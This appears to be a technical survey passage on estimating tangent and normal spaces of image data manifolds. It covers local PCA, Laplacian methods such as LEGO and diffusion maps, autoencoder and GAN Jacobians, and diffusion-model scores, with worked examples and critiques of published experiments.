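Image datasets may have too few images to provide close neighbours. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each handwritten digit. If 6,000 images evenly filled a 10-dimensional ball, the 20 nearest neighbours of the image at the centre would extend to 57% of the ball's radius, since (20/6,000)^(1/10) ≈ 0.57. In two dimensions, they would extend to only 6%. Halving the radius of the 10-dimensional neighbourhood would take about 6 million images of each digit.

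At such distances, local PCA finds the main ways in which broadly similar images differ. The subspace they span may be useful, but it isn't necessarily close to the tangent space at any particular image. Using a larger general collection of photographs may not help, because its variety can also raise k.

### Guarantees with explicit constants

A rate with an unspecified constant doesn't tell us how much data is enough. Lim and colleagues calculate every constant in their guarantee. They allow noise of length at most s, which may vary over the manifold and may depend on the position of the data point. To estimate the tangent spaces to within an angle θ, the radius r must meet three conditions:

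- it must be at least √(2τs), so that the neighbourhood is larger than the noise
- r/τ must be below a limit proportional to sin θ, so that curvature is negligible
- nrᵏ/log n must be above a limit proportional to 1/sin²θ, so that there are enough neighbours.

For data spread evenly over the manifold, the limit on r/τ is

sin θ / (928k(k + 2)^(3/2)).

For the surface of an ordinary sphere of radius 1, where k = 2 and τ = 1, an error of at most 10° requires r to be at most 0.000012. For every tangent plane to be this accurate with 95% probability, the third condition requires about 4 × 10²⁰ data points. For a 10-dimensional sphere in 1,024 dimensions, it requires more than 10⁷⁶.

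Local PCA doesn't need this much data on a sphere. The proof adds up worst cases at every step, so its constants are far from the smallest possible. The guarantee is more useful for seeing which quantities matter. It depends on the ambient dimension only logarithmically, so going from 3 to 1,024 input coordinates at the same k less than doubles the required value of nrᵏ/log n. But s bounds the length of the whole noise vector, and that length grows with d if the noise has a fixed standard deviation in every pixel.

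### The objection to local methods

In *Non-Local Manifold Tangent Learning* (2004), Yoshua Bengio and Martin Monperrus argued that methods relying on nearby points need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the dimension of the manifold, because they learn each tangent space separately and can't use what different parts of the manifold have in common.

In the moving L example, the tangent vector for sliding the letter to the right is nonzero only at the letter's edges. If the letter moves far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, the new tangent vector is perpendicular to the old one. Local PCA at the first position therefore gives no information about the tangent vector at the second, even though the letter slides in the same way at both.

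Covering the family directly takes many pictures. An 8 × 8 letter in a 64 × 64 image has 113 positions along each axis at half-pixel spacing. With 72 angles, 5° apart, this makes about 900,000 pictures of one letter, even though they vary in only three degrees of freedom. In contrast, a single rule for how brightness changes when an image slides would give the tangent vector at every position, and for other letters too.

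Bengio and Monperrus trained one function on the whole dataset to predict the tangent space at any input. It predicted rotations of handwritten characters far from its training data, where a local method failed. Autoencoders and diffusion models can also supply tangent or normal directions, and they too share one set of learned parameters across all inputs.

### LEGO

Another way to use the whole dataset is to start from functions that vary slowly over it. Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, with a method they call LEGO. They aim to keep neighbourhoods small, which limits the effect of curvature, without letting noise dominate the estimate.

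The method starts by linking the data points into a graph, with stronger links between closer points. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that compares a function's value at each point with a weighted average of its values at the linked points. Each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every data point. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the dataset.

Noise gives the manifold a small thickness, and a function has to change quickly to vary across it. Suppose the data fill a strip of length 10 and width 0.2 around a straight line. The eigenfunctions that vary only along the strip have eigenvalues (iπ/10)² for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The slowest eigenfunction that varies across the strip has the eigenvalue (π/0.2)², which equals the eigenvalue for i = 50. The 49 slowest non-constant eigenfunctions therefore vary only along the strip, and their gradients are exactly tangent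 to the line. Kohli and colleagues prove more generally that, for curved manifolds, an eigenfunction that changes substantially across the noise must have an eigenvalue at least of the order of one over the squared thickness.

LEGO turns this into an estimate of the tangent space in four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues, for example 100 of them.
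2. For the first 20 to 40 of these, estimate the gradient at each data point by fitting a linear function to the eigenvector's values at the point's neighbours.
3. Smooth each coordinate of these gradients over the dataset by keeping only the part that the 100 eigenvectors can represent.
4. At each point, collect the gradients in a matrix and take its k leading left singular vectors as a basis of the tangent space.

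The linear fit in the second step penalises large gradients. Without the penalty, the fit becomes unstable when there is very little noise, because the neighbours hardly vary in normal directions and small effects of curvature can produce very large normal gradients.

Kohli and colleagues compared LEGO with local PCA, using the same number of neighbours for both. One test used 10,700 points on a long, rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, with uniform noise of up to 0.0175 perpendicular to the sheet and nine neighbours per point. Another used 3,617 points on part of a torus, with 14 neighbours per point and a maximum noise that varied from 0.01 to 0.06 over the surface. They measured the error at each point as the sum of 1 − cos θ over the principal angles θ between the estimated and true tangent spaces. LEGO was considerably more accurate on both surfaces, and local PCA's error grew much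 faster as they increased the noise. However, noise affects local PCA most when it uses so few neighbours, and the comparison did not include a version of local PCA that chose the best radius at each point.

They also used 8,100 photographs of two figurines, Yoda and a bulldog, turning at different speeds. Two angles determine each picture, so the manifold is a two-dimensional torus. They added uniform noise between −1 and 1 to pixel values that ranged from 0 to 1, then used ordinary PCA to reduce the images to 10 dimensions. Using LEGO's tangent spaces, they laid the data out as a rectangle whose opposite edges match, as expected for a torus, but the layout based on local PCA was unreadable.

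This is an impressive result for such noisy images, but the initial PCA helped both methods. It reduced the images from more than 50,000 pixel values to 10 dimensions, which removed more than 99.9% of the noise's squared length. The experiment therefore tested tangent estimation in 10 dimensions rather than in the full pixel space. Splitting an image classifier's Jacobian would require mapping the estimated directions back to pixels, and any tangent direction outside the 10-dimensional subspace would be lost.

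LEGO can also miss tangent directions in which the data extend only a short way. On the rolled-up sheet, using 10 or 20 gradients gave large errors because the first 20 eigenvectors varied only along the sheet's length, so none of their gradients pointed across its width. Using 40 gradients fixed this, but Kohli and colleagues leave open how many are needed in general, or whether a suitable number always exists. Images could pose a similar problem if, for example, the objects turn through every angle but vary only slightly in brightness.

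The smoothing step may not suit raw images either, because it assumes each coordinate of a gradient changes slowly over the dataset. When the L slides, the coordinate for a given pixel is nonzero only while an edge of the letter passes over that pixel, so a hundred slowly varying functions may represent it poorly. LEGO makes local estimates more robust to noise, but it still needs data dense enough for the graph to follow the manifold, and it doesn't fully resolve Bengio and Monperrus's objection.

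### Tangent vectors from diffusion maps

*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) also uses a graph Laplacian, but applies it to classes of images. It starts from diffusion maps, a method that corrects the graph for uneven sampling so that the graph Laplacian approaches the manifold's Laplacian as the data grow denser.

If all links use the same distance scale, a small scale leaves points in sparse regions almost disconnected, while a scale large enough to connect them blurs the dense regions. To make the links comparable across regions, Mahler and colleagues divide the squared distance between two points by the product of their distances to their own m-th nearest neighbours. They also use the Nyström extension, a standard interpolation method, to extend the eigenvectors from the data points to new inputs, so they can project a new image onto the manifold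 of its class.

The Laplacian contains the tangent spaces because of its product rule. If L is the manifold's Laplacian, with the sign that makes its eigenvalues positive, then any two smooth functions f and g on the manifold satisfy

∇f · ∇g = ½(f Lg + g Lf − L(fg)).

Now let f and g be two of the input coordinates, xᵢ and xⱼ. The gradient of xᵢ along the manifold is the tangent part of the i-th coordinate direction, so the left-hand side is the entry of P in row i and column j. On the unit circle, for example, L is minus the second derivative with respect to the angle θ. Setting f and g to the first coordinate, cos θ, gives ½(2 cos²θ − 2 cos 2θ) = sin²θ. This is 0 at (1, 0) because the first coordinate direction is normal to the circle there.

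For a graph Laplacian, the right-hand side of the same formula is half the weighted average of (yᵢ − xᵢ)(yⱼ − xⱼ) over the neighbours y of x. Apart from a scale factor, this is the covariance matrix of local PCA, with the neighbours weighted and centred on x rather than on their mean. The Laplacian alone therefore adds nothing to local PCA. Any gain in robustness must come from keeping only the slowly varying eigenvectors, which combine information from many neighbourhoods.

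Mahler and colleagues obtain their tangent vectors with the spectral exterior calculus, a method for reconstructing geometric quantities from the Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. They used these vectors to search for images that stay on the manifold of their class but fool a classifier, and found some whose changes they could describe in terms people understand. This shows that the estimated directions can change an image in meaningful ways, but they can still be tilted away from the true tangent space.

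## Finding tangent spaces from autoencoders and other latent-variable models

Local PCA needs close neighbours, which image datasets often lack. A latent-variable model instead fits one function, the decoder, to the whole dataset. The decoder turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and its derivatives with respect to the code give tangent directions at every image it can produce. These directions are exactly tangent to the surface formed by the decoder's images, so how useful they are depends on how well that surface matches the data.

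### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

The simplest model of this kind is the autoencoder. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines it as an encoder network that maps the d input values to k numbers, with k much smaller than d, and a decoder network that maps those k numbers back to d values. They are trained to make the output as close as possible to the input. If both networks are linear, the best they can do is project the data onto the flat surface that PCA finds. Nonlinear networks can fit a curved surface, but training may stop at a suboptimal solution.

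A decoder for the moving letter L could draw the letter from its horizontal position, vertical position and angle. It would use the same parameters at every position, so it would avoid Bengio and Monperrus's objection to local methods.

Two variants can also generate new images. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a distribution over codes, and training pulls these distributions towards a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution. Decoding a random code from the prior gives a new image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the decoder is called the generator, and it is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A standard GAN has no encoder.

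### The tangent space of a decoder's surface

Let D be the d × k Jacobian of the decoder at a code z. If the code moves with velocity v, the image moves with velocity Dv, by the chain rule. Every velocity along the decoder's surface is therefore a combination of the columns of D. If the columns are linearly independent, they span the tangent space of the surface, and the projection onto it is

P = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ.

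The factor in the middle corrects for columns that aren't perpendicular unit vectors. For example, the decoder (cos 2z, sin 2z) traces the unit circle, and at z = 0 its Jacobian has the single column (0, 2). The derivative of the network 4x₁ + 3x₂ with respect to z is 6 there, but its tangent derivative is 3, because the point moves along the circle at a rate of two units per unit of z.

A change of latent coordinates multiplies D on the right by an invertible matrix, which cancels in the formula for P. Two decoders whose outputs form the same surface therefore give the same P at the same image, even if they assign that image completely different codes.

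Orthonormalising the columns of D is more accurate in practice than inverting DᵀD. *Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025) does this for a chaotic physical system. It computes the autoencoder's Jacobian by automatic differentiation, uses a QR decomposition to get a matrix Q with orthonormal columns, and projects with QQᵀ. Another option is to train the decoder so that the columns of D need little correction. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025) describes a penalty that pushes DᵀD towards the identity. When DᵀD equals the identity, P is DDᵀ.

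Computing D takes k forward-mode products, one for each latent number. The code published by Bordt and colleagues instead runs one backward pass per output pixel, or 1,024 passes for their digits, which have only 10 latent numbers. Storage can be the larger problem. Their retina photographs have 150,528 input values and 6,272 latent numbers, so D has about 944 million entries and takes up 3.8 gigabytes per image in single precision. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) calls computing the full set of singular values intractable for high-dimensional latent spaces and estimates only the largest ones, using a randomised method that doesn't form the matrix.

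### Reading tangent directions from the encoder

The encoder also has a Jacobian, a k × d matrix H. Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, used its rows as tangent directions to train classifiers from few labelled images, penalising changes in the classifier's output along the data manifold. If the encoder recovers the code of every generated image, the chain rule gives HD = I, and they conclude that the rows of H span the same space as the columns of D.

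This conclusion needs a further condition. HD = I fixes how H acts on tangent vectors, but we can add to H any matrix whose rows are normal to the surface without changing HD. On the unit circle, take the decoder (cos z, sin z) and an encoder that returns the angle of x plus c(|x|² − 1)/2. The second term is zero on the circle, so the encoder recovers every code (apart from the jump where the angle wraps around). But its gradient at (1, 0) is (c, 1), which is 45° from the tangent direction when c = 1. As with any network, an encoder's values on the surface don't determine the normal part of its Jacobian.

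Something in the training therefore has to suppress that normal part. Kumar and colleagues point to contractive autoencoders, an earlier method that adds a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of H. If HD = I, the tangent part of H is

HP = HD(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ,

which the decoder alone determines. The squared norms of the tangent and normal parts add up, so the penalty is smallest when the normal part is zero, and then the rows of H do span the tangent space. In real training the penalty shrinks the tangent part as well, and only the need to tell the training images apart resists it there.

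The training target can have a similar effect. *MaDeL* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the Jacobian of an encoder trained to predict the clean data point lies in the tangent space to leading order and is insensitive to normal perturbations. With a different target, which the paper calls δ-prediction, the Jacobian lies in the normal space instead, and spans it if the encoder has d − k outputs. These results apply to ideal solutions near a point, so a trained encoder may not satisfy them.

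Kumar and colleagues chose the encoder to save computation. It has few outputs, so the backward passes that most software supported could compute H efficiently. Forward-mode products can now compute D about as efficiently, and D needs no assumption about normal directions.

### Which latent directions to keep

A model often has more latent variables than the data manifold has dimensions, and then some columns of D are close to zero. Orthonormalising the columns turns each of these into a full tangent direction. Suppose a decoder for 784-pixel digits has 100 latent variables, but only 20 noticeably affect the image. Keeping all 100 columns instead of those 20 raises the expected share of a random vector's squared length that lies in the estimated tangent space from 2.6% to 12.8%, though the other 80 directions may be meaningless.

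The usual remedy is to keep only the directions with large singular values. For the decoder, these are the directions in which a unit change of the code moves the image furthest. If H = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ, the encoder's singular values are the reciprocals of the decoder's, so the encoder ranks the same directions in the opposite order. For example, if the decoder maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0.01z₂, 0), its singular values are 1 and 0.01, while the encoder's are 1 and 100. The encoder's leading direction is then the one in which the surface barely extends. Contractive autoencoders avoid this because encoding that direction would add 100² = 10,000 to their training penalty. An encoder trained only to invert a generator has no such penalty, so it can still rank that direction first.

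Kumar and colleagues chose directions differently, mainly because computing a separate singular value decomposition for every image was too slow. They froze the trained GAN and encoder, then inserted two small networks, one to compress the code to 10 numbers and one to expand it again. They trained these two networks to keep the generated image close to the original output, and used the gradients of the 10 numbers with respect to the input as tangent directions. They could not train the GAN itself with only 10 latent numbers, because this approximated the data badly. They therefore used fewer tangent directions than the number of latent numbers the GAN needed to generate the images.

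Another method ranks latent directions by how much the codes vary. The autoencoder in the study of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems had more latent numbers than the manifold has dimensions, so the study applied PCA to the codes and kept only the components before a sharp drop in the spectrum. The number of components kept equalled the manifold's dimension. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, show that variance in the latent space can be misleading. They examined a normalizing flow, an invertible network with as many latent numbers as pixels. The variance of its latent numbers levelled off after about 20, but some with negligible variance still changed the image in meaningful ways. A ranking based on the decoder declined gradually, without a cutoff.

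That ranking uses the average logarithm of the length of each column of D. Galperin and Köthe also applied it to VAEs with 100 latent numbers, trained on 28 × 28 pixel digits. The cutoff was very sharp, but its position depended on β, the weight of the term that pulls codes towards the prior. Raising β left fewer active latent numbers, and the models stopped being useful when β exceeded about 20. When they trained normalizing flows to reconstruct images from the first 10, 20 or 100 latent numbers, a drop appeared after that many latent numbers.

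A clear cutoff can therefore come from the training settings as much as from the data. *Aligning the Unseen in Attributed Graphs* (2026), citing earlier work, states that standard VAEs recover the manifold's dimension even when they distort distances on it. The dependence on β suggests that this is true for some settings at best, and β must be chosen without knowing k.

### Generating a dataset with exact tangent spaces

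Bordt and colleagues avoid the mismatch between the model and the data by replacing the data. In what they call the generative approach, the decoder defines a new dataset:

1. Train a VAE on the original images.
2. Pass the original images through it, and train a labelling network to predict their labels from the codes and reconstructions.
3. Draw random codes from the prior and decode them to get new images.
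4. Label the new images with the labelling network.
5. Compute D at each code to get the tangent space at each new image.

The tangent spaces are then exact, apart from rounding, because the decoder's surface is the data manifold of the new dataset. The input sensitivity of a classifier trained on these images has a well-defined split at each one, and there are no neighbours or noise levels to choose.

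They used this approach to make MNIST32, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits with k = 10 and d = 1,024. The labelling network reproduced 96% of the original test labels. To remove poor images, they accepted each sample with probability p², where p is the labelling network's confidence. An image with a confidence of 0.5 had a 25% chance of being kept, and one with a confidence of 0.99 had a 98% chance. This filtering changes how densely the images cover the surface but not the tangent spaces. It also removes many of the in-between shapes that a single continuous decoder has to produce between digits, which makes the classes easier to separate than in unfiltered samples.

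A classifier with two convolutional layers reached more than 99% accuracy on the new test images, measured against labels that another network supplied. MNIST32 lacks any variation in real handwriting that ten numbers cannot describe. Results on MNIST32 are exact for classifiers of generated digits, but extending them to classifiers of real digits requires a further argument.

### Reconstructing the original images

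For more complicated images, a small latent space doesn't give realistic samples. Bordt and colleagues handle these with a reconstructive approach. They pass the original images through an autoencoder and use the reconstructions, with their original labels, as the new dataset. This approach doesn't need random codes or a labelling network.

The reconstructions lie exactly on the decoder's surface, but they may not fill it. Suppose a decoder has two latent numbers and the encoder sends every image to a code on one curve. The reconstructions then form a curve, but D has two independent columns, so one direction tangent to the decoder's surface is normal to the reconstructed data. In the reconstructive approach, P may therefore include too many directions even for the new dataset, and Bordt and colleagues accordingly describe its tangent spaces as estimates. Drawing random codes from the prior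 avoids this problem because the codes cover the whole latent space.

The latent sizes differ greatly between their datasets.

| Dataset | Approach | Input size d | Latent size k | √(k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | Generative | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 | Generative | 65,536 | 10 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reconstructive | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | Reconstructive | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 |
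| Retina photographs | Reconstructive | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 |

The last column is the chance baseline for the length fraction. Bordt and colleagues give 0.20 for the X-rays, but the sizes they list imply 0.35. The difference matters because a gradient with a length fraction of 0.3 would be well above the first baseline but below the second.

### Detail, realism and the size of the latent space

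A small latent space discards detail. The training loss measures how much the pixels change, regardless of whether the change matters to a classifier. A faint texture that distinguishes two kinds of animal may contribute so little to the squared error that the autoencoder drops it. The texture is a tangent direction of the real photographs, but the decoder's P places it in the normal space. A classifier trained on the real photographs could then appear to respond off the manifold when it is responding to a feature of the data.

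Training a new classifier on the reconstructions removes this inconsistency, because the classifier never sees the detail lost in reconstruction. A standard convolutional network reached 94.1% test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 reconstructions, so 144 numbers per image preserve most of the information that separates the ten classes. A network trained on the original photographs may still rely on different features.

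A larger latent space keeps more detail but makes the split less informative. Bordt and colleagues note that state-of-the-art VAEs of the time needed latent spaces almost as large as the input. At that size, even a random vector lies almost entirely in the tangent space. The models whose surfaces come closest to real photographs are therefore the least useful for splitting a Jacobian, unless a way of selecting directions reduces k. Anders and colleagues, who also project gradients onto estimated tangent spaces, describe the estimation as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets such as ImageNet.

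A further problem with real images is that the decoder gives the tangent space at the reconstruction, not at the original image, and the two can show different objects. If a photograph of a 4 is reconstructed as a 9, the tangent vectors describe how to deform a 9. When Kumar and colleagues trained the generator first and the encoder afterwards, the reconstruction usually didn't resemble the original in content, and its class often changed. Training the generator and encoder together helped, but a considerable fraction of images still changed class. The results improved markedly when the researchers also trained the discriminator to classify reconstructions, paired with their codes, as fake.

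### Good reconstructions with wrong tangent spaces

Even an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee accurate tangent directions. Suppose the data cover the unit circle and a decoder draws a curve whose radius at angle θ is 1 + 0.01 sin(100θ). The curve stays within 0.01 of the circle, but its tangent direction at (1, 0) is (1, 1)/√2, 45° from the true one. With this direction, the tangent energy fraction of 4x₁ + 3x₂ would be 0.98 instead of 0.36. Ruling out such wiggles again requires dense data and a smoothness assumption.

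Agarwala, Dees and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry and Generalization*, tested the derivatives of autoencoders directly. If an autoencoder has k latent numbers and returns every point of a k-dimensional manifold unchanged, the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. They trained 57 fully connected architectures on handwritten digits, with latent sizes from 2 to 20 and ten random seeds each. Excluding the eigenvalues that must be zero, the average was typically close to 1 but always below it, and it fell as the latent size grew beyond 4.

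The number of nonzero eigenvalues did not match the dimension of the data. Very few eigenvalues were below 0.1 in absolute value, even with 20 latent numbers. For the digit 1, whose expected dimension is 8 to 11, at most two of the 20 were that small. Agarwala and colleagues suggest that the extra latent numbers pick up directions of noise, and hope VAEs would separate these out. Their test also can't detect a tilted encoder. In the circle example, DH has eigenvalues 1 and 0 for every value of c, although its kernel is perpendicular to the circle only when c = 0.

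Lee and Luo (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Wasserstein Bounds for Ambient and Latent Smoothing on Data Manifolds*. They trained an autoencoder with 15 latent dimensions on 20 images of handwritten digits, two of each digit. For each image, they used local PCA to find 10 directions from the 30 nearest images of the same digit in the full MNIST training set, weighting closer images more heavily. They then measured how the autoencoder's output responds to steps in those directions. A perfect projection onto a surface containing those directions would give a gain of 1.

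The autoencoder reproduced its training images almost perfectly, with a typical distance of only 0.002 between an image and its reconstruction. But it hardly responded to the ways similar digits differ from those images, with a measured gain of about 0.002. This is less surprising given that Lee and Luo added noise to each code and trained the decoder to return the same image anyway, which favors a decoder that is nearly constant around each of the 20 codes.

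The measurement comes from one network trained on very few images, and Lee and Luo present it as exploratory. The gain also depends on both the size and the direction of the response. Orthonormalising D would discard the size, and the remaining directions could agree with local PCA. Checking this would require the principal angles between the two subspaces, which are not among the four quantities they report. Local PCA is itself a rough estimate for digits, so even a large angle would not show which method was wrong.

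### Surfaces that one code cannot cover

Some surfaces cannot be described by a single continuous code with the same number of dimensions as the surface. Suppose an encoder continuously assigns one number to each point of a circle of radius 1. Let u(θ) be the code at angle θ minus the code at the opposite point. Increasing θ by half a turn flips the sign of u, so u must be zero somewhere, and two opposite points share a code. The decoder outputs only one point for that code, and the two points are a distance 2 apart, so it misses at least one of them by 1 or more. The angle of the moving L has the same problem, because a full turn returns the letter to its starting position.

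A second latent number solves this but makes the decoder's Jacobian D rank-deficient. For example, the decoder z/|z| maps the plane, except for the origin, onto the circle. At z = (1, 0), the columns of D are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so DᵀD has no inverse. In a trained decoder, the first column would probably be small instead of exactly zero, and orthonormalising the columns would add a false tangent direction. The decoder z/|z| is also undefined at the origin, and any smooth approximation to it has to leave the circle near there.

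Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike (2026), in *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases*, instead cover the surface with overlapping patches and train a separate autoencoder on each. Where two patches overlap, decoding with one autoencoder and encoding with the other converts the first one's codes into the second's. They prove that the Jacobians of these conversions describe how the surface's tangent spaces fit together if the reconstructions are exact, the encoders are smooth coordinates, and the latent size equals k.

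In tests on a sphere, a Möbius band, a Klein bottle and a set of 100-pixel images of lines, the method correctly identified which of these surfaces are orientable, meaning that one can choose a consistent sense of rotation over the whole surface. The orientability check uses only the signs of the determinants of the conversion Jacobians, and those signs can all be right even if the estimated tangent spaces are tilted well away from the true ones.

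## Finding normal spaces from diffusion models

Unlike an autoencoder, a diffusion model has no small latent code, and the noise it starts from has as many numbers as the image. The model learns the direction in which to move a noisy image to make it more like the data. Close to the manifold, this direction is almost perpendicular to it. Many such directions span the normal space, and the directions perpendicular to all of them form the tangent space.

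### The score

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every coordinate of the data, and let p_σ be the density of the result. The score is the gradient of its logarithm,

s(x) = ∇log p_σ(x).

A diffusion model is a single network trained to approximate the score at many noise levels σ, usually by predicting the noise added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and follows the score while lowering σ.

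For data on a manifold, σ²s(x) is the weighted average of y − x over all points y on the manifold, with weights proportional to the data density at y times exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²). As σ shrinks, the weights concentrate on the point nearest to x, so the score points towards it. The line from x to this nearest point meets the manifold at a right angle, because otherwise another nearby point on the manifold would be closer to x.

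If the manifold is a flat subspace through the origin, the separation is exact. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) splits the score into a part within the subspace and a perpendicular part, which in the notation used here is −(I − P)x/σ². The perpendicular part grows without limit as σ approaches zero, while the part within the subspace depends on how the data are distributed there.

For example, suppose the data lie on the unit circle, σ = 0.01, and the logarithm of the data density rises along the circle at a rate of 1 at the point (1, 0). At (1.02, 0), the score has a normal part of about 0.02/0.01² = 200, pointing back to the circle, and a tangent part of about 1, so the score is within 0.3° of the normal direction. Halving σ roughly quadruples the normal part and leaves the tangent part about the same. In *When Scores Learn Geometry*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove more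 generally that, at low noise, the score's information about the manifold is stronger than its information about the density on it by a factor of order 1/σ².

At (1, 0) itself, the normal part is only about 0.5, because only the circle's curvature contributes to it, while the tangent part is still about 1. The score at a clean data point is therefore a poor guide to the normal space, and the input has to be moved off the manifold first.

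### From scores to a tangent space

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) turned this into an estimator in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. Their theorem assumes the data lie exactly on a compact manifold, with a smooth density that is never zero on it. For any fixed point close enough to the manifold to have a unique nearest point on it, the angle between the score and the direction to that nearest point goes to zero as σ does, so the ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part also goes to zero.

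To estimate the tangent space at a data point x:

1. Choose a small σ and make 4d noisy copies of x.
2. Compute the score at each copy with the trained diffusion model.
3. Make the scores the columns of a d × 4d matrix S, and take its singular value decomposition.
4. Sort the d singular values from largest to smallest and find the largest drop between neighbours. The number of values before the drop estimates d − k.
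5. Use the left singular vectors after the drop as the columns of B, and set P = BBᵀ.

Stanczuk and colleagues wanted only the dimension k, so they stopped at the fourth step, but the fifth needs no further computation.

There must be many more copies than normal directions. In each normal direction, the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1/σ. If k is much smaller than d, random matrix theory puts the normal singular values of S between about √d/σ and 3√d/σ for 4d copies. With only d copies, the smallest could be close to zero and be mistaken for tangent singular values. *Losing dimensions* (Achilli, Ventura and colleagues, 2024) avoids this randomness by making the d perturbations perpendicular to each other, which needs a quarter as many scores.

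### Tests on manifolds of known dimension

Stanczuk and colleagues first tested the method on spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space and got estimates of 11 and 51. A k-dimensional sphere lies in a flat space of k + 1 dimensions, so the extra direction may be the radial one, which is normal to the sphere. If so, splitting a Jacobian with these estimates would put the network's whole response to radial steps in the tangent part.

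The curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) was a harder test for linear methods because it is one-dimensional but curves through all 100 dimensions. The estimated dimension was 1 with the diffusion model and 98 with probabilistic PCA, a linear method that sets the number of components automatically.

They also combined two spheres in one dataset, one of dimension 10 and radius 1, the other of dimension 30 and radius 0.25. The estimate was 10 or 31, depending on the data point, so the method can estimate a dimension that varies across a dataset.

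The remaining tests used two families of 32 × 32 pixel images. In the first, k squares have fixed positions and sizes, and only their brightness varies, so the images fill part of a flat k-dimensional space. In the second, k blurred spots have fixed centres and varying widths, which makes the manifold curved. The table compares the estimates with those of local PCA, probabilistic PCA and a maximum-likelihood estimator that uses the distances from each point to its five nearest neighbours.

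| Data | True k | Diffusion model | Local PCA | Neighbour distances | Probabilistic PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 11 | 9.6 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 51 | 35.5 | 51 |
| Winding curve | 1 | 1 | 32 | 1.0 | 98 |
| Squares | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Squares | 20 | 22 | 20 | 15.0 | 20 |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 78 | 37.7 | 99 |
| Blurred spots | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8.9 | 136 |
| Blurred spots | 20 | 21 | 20 | 16.3 | 264 |
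| Blurred spots | 100 | 98 | 18 | 39.7 | 985 |

Stanczuk and colleagues say only their method was consistently accurate on the blurred spots. This is true over the whole range, but local PCA was exact at 10 and 20 dimensions, where the diffusion model's estimates were slightly too high. The diffusion model's clear advantage is at 100 dimensions. The researchers attribute this to the neural network's architecture making better use of the available data.

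All of these tests count dimensions, and none of them measures the principal angles between the estimated and true tangent spaces.

### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, where the true dimension is unknown, Stanczuk and colleagues took the highest estimate from 500 images of each digit. The results ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Local PCA gave 38 for the whole dataset, and neighbour distances gave about 14. As a check, they trained autoencoders with different latent sizes, and the reconstruction error fell little beyond a size of about 152. This suggests that the lower estimates miss real variation, though extra latent dimensions can also encode noise in the images.

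Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, repeated the measurement with their own diffusion model. They also found 66 for the digit 1, but their estimates were lower for the digit 9 (104) and the digit 4 (73 instead of 107). On small clothing images, their estimates ranged from 125 to 596 out of 784 dimensions, depending on the garment.

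Differences in k change what counts as a high tangent fraction, because the chance baseline for the length fraction is 0.13 when k = 14, 0.44 when k = 152 and 0.87 when k = 596.

### Second derivatives of the log-density

The noisy copies show how the score changes around x. The score's Jacobian, which is the Hessian of log p_σ, measures this change directly. For a flat manifold, the Hessian has eigenvalue −1/σ² in every normal direction. If the data are Gaussian with variance τ² along a tangent direction, the eigenvalue there is −1/(σ² + τ²), which is much closer to zero when τ is much larger than σ.

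Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Landing with the Score*, use this to get the tangent projection without a singular value decomposition. They show that x + σ²s(x) approaches the nearest point on the manifold as σ goes to 0, and that its Jacobian approaches the tangent projection at that point:

P ≈ I + σ²∇²log p_σ(x).

They apply it to optimisation, where each step has to follow the tangent part of an objective's gradient. The same formula can split a classifier's input gradient g. The tangent part is Pg ≈ g + σ²(∇²log p_σ)g, which takes a single forward-mode product through the score network to compute. For the function 4x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 0) on the circle, the Hessian of log p_σ is close to −1/σ² in the first direction and small in the second, so the gradient (4, 3) becomes approximately (0, 3).

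Away from the manifold, curvature rescales the tangent part, as it does for any function of the nearest point. At distance ρ from the centre of the circle, the factor is about 1/ρ. The eigenvectors still point in the right directions, so building P from them is safer.

Chen, Li and Yao (2026), in *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives*, estimate the tangent space from the eigenvectors of the Hessian's k largest eigenvalues. They assume that the clean data cover the manifold evenly and that the noise is Gaussian. Under these conditions, a gap of order 1/σ² separates the tangent eigenvalues from the normal ones, and the sine of the largest principal angle between the estimated and true tangent spaces is at most a constant times σ². If k is unknown, it can be estimated at points close to the manifold from the position of the largest gap between eigenvalues.

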